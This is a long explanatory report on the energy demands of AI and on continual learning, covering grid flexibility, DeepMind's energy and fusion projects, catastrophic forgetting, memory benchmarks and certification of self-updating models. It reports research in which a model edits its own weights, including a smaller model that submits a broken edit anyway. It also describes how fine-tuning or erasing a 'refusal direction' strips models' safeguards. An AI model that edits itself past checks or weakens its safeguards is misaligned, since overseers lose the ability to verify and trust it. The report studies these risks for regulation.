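| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours | About 31% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the study's figures. Since 76 GW is 10% of the combined peak, the peak is about 760 GW. With a load factor of 53%, average demand is about 400 GW. Adding a constant 126 GW would raise that by about 31%, which just reaches the bottom of Hassabis's range.

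The bargain would suit a data centre that is waiting for a connection. With a cut of 0.25%, it would lose the equivalent of 22 hours at full power each year, and in nearly 90% of the affected hours it could keep at least half its load running. It would lose as much running time from a one-year delay as from 400 years of such cuts. It could also switch to batteries or move work to another site.

However, Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines and the time that power stations need to start up or change their output, so less new load would fit in practice. They also warned that the United States would still need new power stations and lines. Most of the gain comes from customers agreeing to use less at certain hours. AI can help schedule these reductions, but a simple contract can also achieve them. Above all, fuller use of a grid does not save energy, because the same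 power stations run for more hours and burn more fuel. Even if Hassabis is right about the 30%, fuller use would help companies power AI without offsetting any of the energy that AI uses.

Companies have begun to act on this idea. Google, Nvidia and the software firm Emerald AI founded an alliance, with Anthropic's participation, that aims to free 100 GW of existing American grid capacity, according to The News International's *Google, Nvidia, Anthropic bet on smarter grids for AI’s power crunch* (2026). Google is also paying the energy company Voltus to build a one-gigawatt "virtual power plant" in the region of PJM, the largest grid operator in North America, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google funds a 1GW virtual power plant with Voltus in PJM*. This is a network of customers and batteries that can reduce demand or supply power on request. In Britain, National Grid, which owns transmission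 lines, is working with Emerald AI on a trial of flexible data centres. The 100 GW target is close to the Duke study's middle estimate, but none of these projects has yet shown that it can free capacity on that scale.

### What DeepMind's energy projects achieved

DeepMind's best-documented energy saving is in Google's own data centres. Its researchers trained neural networks on past readings of temperatures, pump speeds and power use to predict how changing the settings would affect energy use. In 2016, when operators followed the system's recommendations at one centre, the energy used for cooling fell by up to 40%. Two years later Google let a new version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of many possible actions, and chose the one that would use the least energy within safety limits. Savings began at 12% and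 reached about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data.

Those savings apply to a small part of the centre's electricity use. The 40% cut in cooling energy reduced overhead, meaning all energy not used for computing, by 15%. Google's centres use roughly a tenth as much energy on overhead as on computing, so a 15% cut saves between 1% and 2% of the whole site's electricity. AI computing is growing fast enough to use up that saving within weeks.

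DeepMind also forecast the output of American wind farms with 700 megawatts of capacity 36 hours ahead, which let Google promise deliveries to the grid in advance. Google reported in 2019 that this had raised the value of the wind power by roughly 20%, although it did not increase the amount of electricity the farms generated.

DeepMind has achieved less with national grids. Memoori's *DeepMind and National Grid Announce Potential Partnership* described early talks between the two companies in 2017, when Hassabis hoped to cut Britain's energy use by 10% through optimisation alone. The talks had ended by 2019 without an agreement. The figure he gave Stebbings was three to four times as high, though he may have been measuring something else.

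Later work has come from Tapestry, a grid project at Alphabet's research laboratory X. Google announced in *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* that Tapestry, with technology from Google DeepMind, would help PJM connect new power stations faster. Latitude Media reported that one Tapestry tool checks applications of up to 6,000 pages for errors in minutes instead of weeks. This shortens one step of a long process and saves no energy directly. Tapestry is also helping NESO, Britain's National Energy System Operator, decide which power stations and batteries should run at each moment. NESO expects lower costs but has not reported any measured savings. A third project, with the cable maker CTC Global, uses sensors to find out how much current a power line can safely carry. CTC's chief executive told Semafor that lines could carry up to 120% of their previous capacity,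 but the product was still being piloted.

Other organisations have already measured savings on working grids. The British start-up Open Climate Fix halved NESO's errors in forecasting solar power, which saves £30 million a year in reserve costs, according to an independent review cited by Xinhua. Two American power companies, NextEra and Santee Cooper, reported savings of $20 million from better choices of which plants to run and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts (Larson (2026), *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). These savings are useful, but they are far less than a third of a grid's costs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities hold back from wider use partly because AI's results are uneven and hard to audit. Hassabis's complaint about inconsistent models therefore applies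 to one of the ways he expects AI to make up for the energy it uses.

### Whether AI could repay its energy use

The IEA's figures offer some support for Hassabis's broader claim. The agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI, in industry as well as on grids, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what all data centres are likely to use in 2030. If these savings happen, AI will save much more energy than it uses directly.

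But the estimate assumes that companies overcome the obstacles to adoption, and the IEA found in a survey that many energy companies lack the necessary skills and data. The IEA also calculates that if AI speeds up economic growth, this could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Data centres would account for about 0.8% of final energy consumption at their 2030 level. On these rough numbers, AI reduces total energy use only if the growth effect stays below about 2%. If the effect is larger, people would be richer but would use more energy, and Hassabis would need the new technologies on his list to make up the difference.

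Fusion is the most ambitious of these, and DeepMind has worked on it for years. A fusion reactor heats hydrogen until it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, in which atomic nuclei join and release energy. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber whose magnets must respond very quickly to keep the plasma away from the walls. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then used it on a real tokamak, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the plasma in several complex shapes. DeepMind cited this result to Nuclear Engineering International when it began its current partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in October 2025. The experiment showed that AI can control a plasma, but it did not produce net energy.

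CFS is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* says the two companies will use TORAX, DeepMind's plasma simulator, to look for better ways of running the machine. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that CFS planned to turn SPARC on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. As of August 2026, only one machine had got more energy out of a fusion reaction than it put in, and Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026) said the company expected SPARC to be next.

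SPARC is a demonstration machine and would not supply electricity to customers even if it succeeded. CFS plans to connect its first power plant, the 400-megawatt ARC, to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. Running all year, ARC would generate 3.5 TWh. About 270 such plants would be needed to supply the data centres that the IEA expects in 2030.

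## Learning after training without forgetting

The first missing ability that Hassabis named was continual learning. More chips and electricity let a laboratory train a larger model, but they do not provide this ability by themselves. A major obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training damages a model's older abilities. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks that learned one set of sums and then another.

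### How new training overwrites old abilities

Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 1. In task B both inputs are 1, and the right output is 0. Both weights start at 0. Training on task A changes only w₁, because the second input is 0, so w₂ doesn't affect the output. The weights end at (1, 0), and the network does task A perfectly.

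An engineer then trains the same network on task B. At first, the network outputs 1, which is too high. Lowering either weight would reduce the error by the same amount, so the training program lowers both equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the output is 0. The network has learned task B, but on task A it now gives 0.5 instead of 1.

Weights of (1, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training did not find them because the loss for task B doesn't measure performance on task A, so moving w₁ from 1 to 0.5 lowered the loss with no penalty for the harm to task A. If the engineer had mixed examples of both tasks, any fall in w₁ would have raised the loss on task A, and training would have converged to (1, −1).

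The same thing happens in a language model, where each of billions of weights helps with many tasks. Replay, which the next section covers, reduces the damage by mixing old material into the new training, but it needs more computation the more the model has to keep. An engineer can also make smaller updates to the weights or stop training early, but then the model learns less of the new material. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping what a network has learned) and plasticity (its capacity to learn something new).

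### Protecting the important weights

Hassabis has worked on this problem for at least ten years. He co-authored *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which presented an early remedy, elastic weight consolidation, as a step towards AGI. He and his colleagues took the idea from the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow, and they stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters shrink those connections, the mouse loses the skill.

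Elastic weight consolidation imitates this by making some weights harder to move. While the network learns task B, the training program minimises

loss = loss on task B + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how much that weight matters to task A, and the engineer chooses λ to set how strongly to protect that task. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

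The formula comes from probability theory, which can represent everything the network learned from task A as a probability distribution over possible weights. Kirkpatrick and his co-authors approximated this distribution by a bell curve centred on the old values, narrow for weights that task A depends on and wide for the others. The widths come from the Fisher information, which a program can calculate from how steeply the network's outputs on task A change with each weight. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the curve.

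In the two-weight example, task A depends entirely on w₁, so F₁ is 1 and F₂ is 0. The spring holds w₁ at 1, w₂ moves freely, and training ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. Equal springs on both weights would do worse. With λ = 1, training would end at (⅔, −⅓), which is off by ⅓ on each task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They made a series of tasks from images of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the old tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value left the network too little freedom to learn the new ones. Earlier methods had coped with about two shuffles, but with elastic weight consolidation the network learned a long series with only a modest rise in errors.

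They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Under ordinary training, its total score stayed below 1 because it forgot each game as it learned the next. With the penalty, it learned to play several games. But it also had help from a component that recognised which game it was playing, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few parameters reserved for each game.

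A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested the penalty on shuffled and rotated digits and confirmed that it greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. The penalty is harder to apply to a language model, which has no short list of old tasks from which to calculate each weight's importance. The training program also has to store two extra numbers for every weight. In 2016, Kirkpatrick's team called the lack of continual-learning algorithms a key barrier to AGI, and Hassabis still named it as a gap in 2026.

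### Changing fewer weights

Another approach is to leave most of the network alone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large table of weights W and trains a small correction:

new table = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide, so together they contain few numbers. If B's width, called the rank, is 32, the correction to a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights has about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Engineers can later remove the correction to restore the original model. But a small correction can hold only a limited amount of new knowledge, and while it is in place it affects every input that passes through the table, including inputs unrelated to the new material.

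Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a more selective method in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each contain trainable weights. For each token, the model looks up only the best-matching slots, 32 in each of four parallel searches. Training can therefore change one piece of knowledge without touching most of the others.

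Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and training every slot that a new text used still caused severe forgetting. Lin's team therefore scored each slot in the way a search engine picks out the distinctive words of a document:

score = share of lookups that go to this slot × log[(N + 1) ÷ (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is about 4.6. The training program updated the 500 highest-scoring slots and froze everything else.

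Lin and her co-authors then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Full training on the new facts cut that score by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. Sparse updating cut it by 11% while the model learned the new facts at least as well. In another test, the model read 1,824 passages from Wikipedia one at a time. With sparse updating, it again learned as much as with the other methods and forgot much less.

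This is strong evidence that forgetting depends on which weights training changes. However, the model was tiny by 2026 standards, and both tests measured recall of facts, which is easier to confine to a few slots than a new skill would be. The model also had its memory layer from the start of pre-training, whereas *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already-trained models. In its experiments, sparse updates again caused little forgetting, while full training produced little learning and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

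### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training method matters as much as the choice of weights. Developers post-train models both by imitation of worked answers and by reinforcement learning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on the same new tasks in *RL's Razor*. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method, varying the settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

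Reinforcement learning and imitation raised the models' scores on the new task to similar levels, but the models kept nearly all their old abilities with reinforcement learning and lost much more with imitation. In mathematics, even a small gain from imitation came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

This is because most tasks have many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning finds those closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers correctly in wording X 20% of the time, correctly in wording Y 5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding correct answers makes both wordings more common in the same ratio, until the model uses X 80% of the time and Y 20%. If the developer instead trains the model to imitate worked answers that all use Y, this pushes it to use Y every time, even though X is just as correct.

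Shenfeld's team measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

KL = Σ p(answer) × log[p(answer) ÷ q(answer)]

They took p from the original model and q from the retrained one, and averaged the result over questions from the new task. In a small test network, this average accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. With p and q swapped, it accounted for 93% in the small network, and the example above gives 1.4 for reinforcement learning and 3.0 for imitation.

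To check that distance was the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels lay closest to the small network's existing outputs and trained it to imitate them. The network then forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well, and some small changes did more harm than some large ones. Even with each change weighted by the Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation, their size explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

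These results help explain how developers can put a model through many rounds of reinforcement learning without ruining it. But reinforcement learning can reward only successful attempts, so it cannot teach a model a fact it would almost never guess, such as the name of a customer's new product. New facts have to come from outside, through imitation or something like sparse updating. Shenfeld's team also tested only models of moderate size, and could not explain why a shift on one task disrupts another.

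### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough on changing tasks can also lose its plasticity, meaning that it learns each new task less well than a freshly initialized network would. At the start, its random weights make its units respond to inputs in many different ways. After long training, some units give almost the same output for every input, and the gradients used to update their weights shrink towards zero.

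Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his group demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row and found a severe loss of plasticity. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to new random values. This kept the networks learning throughout the image experiments and in a first trial with reinforcement learning.

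A system that learned for years would need to protect its old knowledge and restore its plasticity. Continual backpropagation only restores plasticity, while freezing weights or pulling them toward their old values only protects old knowledge. Developers currently avoid the problem by training a new model every few months.

### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported a method for changing a model's weights without training, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and its marked answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could write programs to inspect and change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The software blocked every attempt to calculate a gradient, the slope that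 training uses to adjust weights, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, u, along which they differed. Its first edits, in a late layer, made things worse. It then moved to an early layer and weakened that direction by 5% in two tables of weights:

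W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

This raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Fan's team then added a check on practice problems that the model could not see, and ran eight more sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted an edit in each of the other three. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

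The results depended heavily on model size. A two-billion-parameter model from the same family made no edit. The four- and nine-billion-parameter versions added random noise to their weights, which broke them. The nine-billion version submitted its edit anyway, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest version measured something before changing it and dropped the edits that failed.

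Fan and colleagues also gave the large model a copy of itself in which they had overwritten eight rows of one table with noise. The copy could solve nothing until the model found the damaged table and trimmed its extreme values. The model also trimmed 19 healthy tables, and the copy's accuracy rose to only 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Trimming the damaged table alone would have raised it to 55%.

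The experiment shows that a model can diagnose and fix a fault in itself using few resources. It is a modest result for continual learning, because the model improved mainly by finishing more answers within the length limit. In one case, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times. The edit removed this fault but taught the model no new mathematics. Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the improvement across sessions came from finding better edits, not from accumulating them.

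Two related projects do let edits accumulate. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the edited model writes the next edit, and the software keeps a change only if it passes a hidden test. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents that carry out tasks in an environment and revise themselves each night. The accepted edit reduced wasted steps, and again only the 27-billion-parameter version produced an edit that lasted.

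### Learning in the context window

Most products that adapt to their users do so without changing any weights. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in a talk that the data company Snorkel AI published as *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) that a system can keep what it learns in the context window, in notes or a database outside the model, or in the weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing the context.

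Text in the context window cannot damage the weights, and a user can delete it. But the model has to process it again for each request or keep the results of that processing in memory, and the lesson disappears when the text leaves the window. A lesson trained into the weights requires no extra computation for later answers, but it is much harder to find and remove.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to measure whether systems improve with experience. It has six sequences of related tasks in which something learned early should help later. In one, an agent fixes bugs in the same two code repositories. In another, it plays poker against opponents with fixed habits. In a third, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names. Halfway through the questions, the database changes, and some of what the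 agent has learned becomes false.

A strong model might score well without learning anything, so Asawa's team ran each system twice. In one run it kept its experience from task to task, and in the other they wiped its memory after every task. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A gain of 100% would mean that experience raised the system's score to the maximum. In a sequence of 12 sales forecasts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.835 out of 1 with its full history in the context window and 0.432 without it. Its score rose by 0.403 out of a possible 0.568, a gain of 71%.

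The table gives average gains over the six sequences for nine of the 12 systems. "Full history" means the system kept everything in the window. With a notepad, the model wrote its own notes. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems, and Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
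| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. The margins of error support a weaker claim, that no memory system was clearly better than keeping the full history, a method Hassabis called "a bit brute force". With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and the full history gained the same amount, and the most expensive memory system was among the worst.

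The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the published scores, the leading system gained 71% in sales forecasting, 23% to 25% in the database, programming and radio-monitoring tasks, 7% in a series of medical studies, and 3% in poker. Without the sales task, its average gain would be about 16%.

Experience sometimes made a system worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the standard forced bet) over 120 hands of poker when it had a notepad, but 317 when its memory was wiped after every hand. In sales forecasting, an agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. When its score fell slightly, it predicted that annual sales would rise from 321 to 580 within five years. It gave the latest feedback far more weight than years of earlier evidence.

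An agent in the medical task had the opposite problem. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies that each recorded different details. At the fifteenth study, it decided that 28 of the groups did not apply and gave them all the same estimate, even though earlier studies had covered the details that defined those groups. It earned almost nothing for that study.

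The results date from the spring. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems and no models released in the autumn. Newer models may do better, although Opus 4.7 gained no more than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 11 frontier model versions on longer sequences of office work, in which an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. It still found continual learning to be a key challenge.

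None of the systems in Asawa's benchmark changes its weights. Asawa expects weight-based methods to win in the long run, but said in August that few of them could yet show the necessary learning on realistic tasks. Researchers have mostly tested weight-based methods on small models and narrow tasks, and context-based methods on leading models and realistic work. Hassabis's claim that nobody has quite solved the problem is true of both approaches.

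### What a certificate covers if the weights change

In the same interview, Hassabis proposed that independent bodies certify AI models. In the transcript from Versolexis, he suggests benchmarks for undesirable properties such as deception, and a "kitemark" to show companies and consumers that a model has certain safeguards. Government AI safety institutes would run the tests, and an international body similar to the atomic energy agency would coordinate them.

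This proposal is hard to combine with continual learning, because a safety test examines a model's current weights and further training changes them. In the forgetting experiments, training on 1,000 harmless trivia facts was enough to wreck a small model's general knowledge. Training can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful examples removed most of those in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that ordinary, harmless training data weakened them as well.

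Very small edits can have the same effect. Fan's team cite work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Arditi's team made models stop refusing by erasing that direction from the weights. The 27-billion-parameter model used the same kind of edit on itself to finish its answers sooner. An edit with a harmless purpose could accidentally weaken refusals, and a test of mathematical accuracy would not reveal it.

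A regulator could require new tests after every update. This would work for a laboratory that releases a few versions a year, but not for a service that gives each of a million customers their own weights. Frequent updates also make a serious fault more likely. If each nightly update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one within a year would be 31%. Small losses could also add up if a regulator accepted any update that was at most 1% worse than the version before. After 50 such updates, a model could have lost 39% of its performance on a safety test. Each new version therefore needs to be compared with the one the regulator originally certified.

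Medical regulators have faced a version of this problem. Software that analyzes scans can improve as it processes more of them, but early approvals covered only programs that did not change. In 2022, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer lists its planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs new approval.

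The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a detailed protocol for each type of change, while the European rule requires the provider to define the changes and their effect on performance in advance.

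In both systems, the approval covers the software and a procedure for changing it. Similarly, the British Standards Institution awards the real Kitemark to products such as motorcycle helmets, and its inspectors return to the factory to check that new helmets still meet the standard. A certificate for a learning model could limit which weights may change, require a fixed set of safety tests after each update, and require the developer to restore the previous version if a test fails. For self-edited models, Fan's team recommend a safety evaluation of every new version and a person's approval before anyone uses it. Developers could also use the divergence measure from Shenfeld's team, which takes little compute, to decide when to run fuller tests, although the team showed only that it predicts lost abilities, not lost safeguards.

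The medical approach, however, depends on the software having a narrow purpose. A manufacturer can promise that its software will still detect 90% of tumours after an update, and a hospital can check. A general model has no complete list of uses, so its developer cannot specify in advance every behaviour that must stay the same. Fixing the weights would not solve this either, because a system that keeps notes can change its behaviour while its certified model stays the same.

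## Sleep-like consolidation of new knowledge

Hassabis thinks AI could copy the way the brain takes in new experience every day while keeping most of what it already knew. In the transcript from Versolexis, he says he has "thought for a while" that AI may need something like the replay and consolidation of memories during sleep. He returned to the idea in an interview published in Chinese in Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), saying that only a small part of what a system takes in is worth keeping, and that the hard part is extracting it and merging it with existing knowledge without overwriting what is already there.

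Google's researchers have tried versions of sleep-like consolidation twice, first at DeepMind on video games and a decade later at Google Research on language models. Both attempts draw on a theory of memory that Hassabis helped revise.

### Memory and replay in the brain

In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterward, Molaison could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. His case suggested that the brain needs the hippocampus to record new events but keeps much of its older knowledge elsewhere, chiefly in the neocortex, its folded outer layer. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to patients with this condition, because nothing passes from a model's context window into its weights.

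Recordings from rats show that a healthy hippocampus replays new experiences during sleep. Its place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded many of these cells while rats slept, explored, and slept again. Cells that had fired together during exploration did so more often in the second sleep than in the first. In 2002, Albert Lee and Wilson found that the sleeping rats' cells also repeated the order in which they had fired on a track, about 20 times faster. Later recordings showed the visual cortex replaying the same experience at the same time as the hippocampus.

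None of this proves that replay helps memory, which Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested directly in 2009. Most replay happens during ripples, short bursts of activity in the hippocampus. The researchers used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples while rats rested after training in a maze. These rats learned the maze less well than rats that received pulses outside the ripples.

James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 why a brain would need two memory systems. They called their account complementary learning systems. A simple learning rule shows the problem:

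new estimate = old estimate + ε × (observation − old estimate)

Suppose a learner has seen only birds that fly, so it estimates the probability that a bird can fly as 1. Then it sees a penguin. With a high learning rate, ε = 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.5, and a single exception has ruined a good generalisation. With a low rate, ε = 0.01, the estimate drops only to 0.99, so the learner keeps its general knowledge but learns almost nothing from the penguin.

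In the 1995 theory, the cortex learns slowly, while the hippocampus learns quickly and avoids interference by storing each episode in a small, largely separate group of cells. The hippocampus then replays the episode to the cortex many times, mixed in with other experience. McClelland's team showed the benefit of mixing in a small neural network that already knew about several animals. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but lost much of what it knew about the others. When they mixed the penguin in with the other animals, it learned more slowly but kept what it knew about them.

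Dharshan Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in 2016. They argued that the hippocampus can favour rewarding or surprising events in replay, so that the cortex doesn't only learn whatever happens most often. They also accepted that the cortex sometimes learns fast. In an experiment that Dorothy Tse and colleagues published in 2007, rats spent weeks learning where in an arena to find each flavour of food. They could then learn a new pairing in a single trial and, two days later, recall it without a hippocampus. New information that fits an existing framework seems to need much less replay.

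Neuroscientists widely accept that people need the hippocampus to form new memories of events, and that replay occurs and supports some kinds of learning. They disagree about where old memories are stored. The traditional view is that memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that vivid memories of particular events always depend on it, and that the cortex can take over only general knowledge. If they are right, an AI built on this model would have to keep its fast store permanently, because consolidation would not preserve the details.

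Researchers also dispute the purpose of replay. Rats replay routes while awake, sometimes in reverse, and occasionally replay routes they have never taken, which looks more like planning than storage. The function of dreams is the most speculative part. Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) argue in *Discovery by Dreaming* that the measurable value of consolidation comes from combining experiences that have never occurred together, not just from preventing forgetting.

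### Experience replay in the Atari agent

DeepMind used replay in the agent that made its name. Volodymyr Mnih, Hassabis and colleagues described it in 2015. It learned Atari games from the screen and the score, using a network that predicted the future reward from each possible move. After a move, the training program reduced this error:

loss = (reward + 0.99 × best predicted value on the next screen − predicted value of the move)²

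Consecutive frames of a game make bad training examples because they look almost the same. If the program trains the network only on the latest frames, the network adapts to the current situation and loses what it learned about others. The program's own choices make this worse, because once it starts moving mostly left, the new frames show mostly the left side of the screen and the network learns little about the right.

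The DeepMind team solved this with experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had introduced in 1992. The program stored its last million steps, each consisting of a screen, a move, a reward and the next screen. After every four moves, it drew 32 stored steps at random and trained the network on them. Neighbouring examples therefore came from different moments in different games, and the program used each step about eight times on average. When the team switched replay off and changed nothing else, the average score fell from 317 to 10 in Breakout and from 1,089 to 373 in Space Invaders.

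Random replay is as likely to pick a dull moment as a decisive one. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind soon changed the agent to replay a step more often if the network had predicted its outcome badly, and this version beat random replay on 41 of 49 games. Choosing steps this way is a crude form of the selection Hassabis asked for in June. But neither version could accumulate skills from game to game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

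Replay works for language models too. In 2024, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued to train models on hundreds of billions of new tokens while mixing in some of the original text. They used 5% original text when the new text was similar to it and 25% when the new text was German. The updated models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on all the text, with much less compute. A laboratory can use this method to update a model every few months, but it is far too cumbersome for teaching a model a lesson from a single conversation. It also requires access to the original text.

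### Nested Learning and the Hope model

A network could imitate the brain's fast and slow learners by changing some weights often and others rarely. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) presented such a design, intended to reduce or completely avoid catastrophic forgetting.

Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers relate each token to the others in the window, so they respond to new text at once but keep nothing when the window closes. Feedforward blocks hold much of the knowledge from training and never change after release. Behrouz and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a scale and fill in the middle with a chain of feedforward blocks, each with its own interval C. When the number of tokens the model has read reaches a multiple of C, that block updates:

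new weights = old weights − sum over the last C tokens of (step size × slope of the loss)

Each block's weights change only at the end of its update interval. If the three blocks have intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, they update ten times, twice and once, respectively, while the model reads 10,000 tokens. If one block overwrites something useful, another may still hold it, and further training can restore it to the block that lost it.

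Hope combines this chain with a component, related to the Titans memory module, that adjusts its own learning rule as it processes input. A second version uses ordinary attention in place of that component. Behrouz's team also converted Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters by giving their feedforward blocks different update intervals and training them on 15 billion more tokens.

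The researchers tested the converted models on Manchu and Kalamang (an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers), neither of which the original models knew. The models read material on one language and then the other, and had to translate from both into English. The ordinary Llama, which could use only its context window, lost nearly all it had gained from the material. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary Llama's results from studying each language separately.

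The researchers also trained versions of Hope from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 760 million parameters, Hope averaged 52.3% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 50.1% for a transformer. But Hope was much worse at finding the right entry among many in a text of 16,000 tokens, succeeding 14.8% of the time, against 61.4% for the transformer. The version of Hope with attention scored 60.8%. Updating blocks at different speeds is therefore no substitute for attention. It also added little to attention, since the transformer and the version of Hope with attention were never more than 3.3 points apart outside the easiest retrieval test.

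### Google's sleep framework

Hope updates its blocks while it processes input. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) add an offline phase in which the model takes in nothing new. Behrouz and Mirrokni presented this work to a wider audience in October in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. A first version of the paper was public by September 2025, so the paper was not a response to Hassabis's remarks in April 2026.

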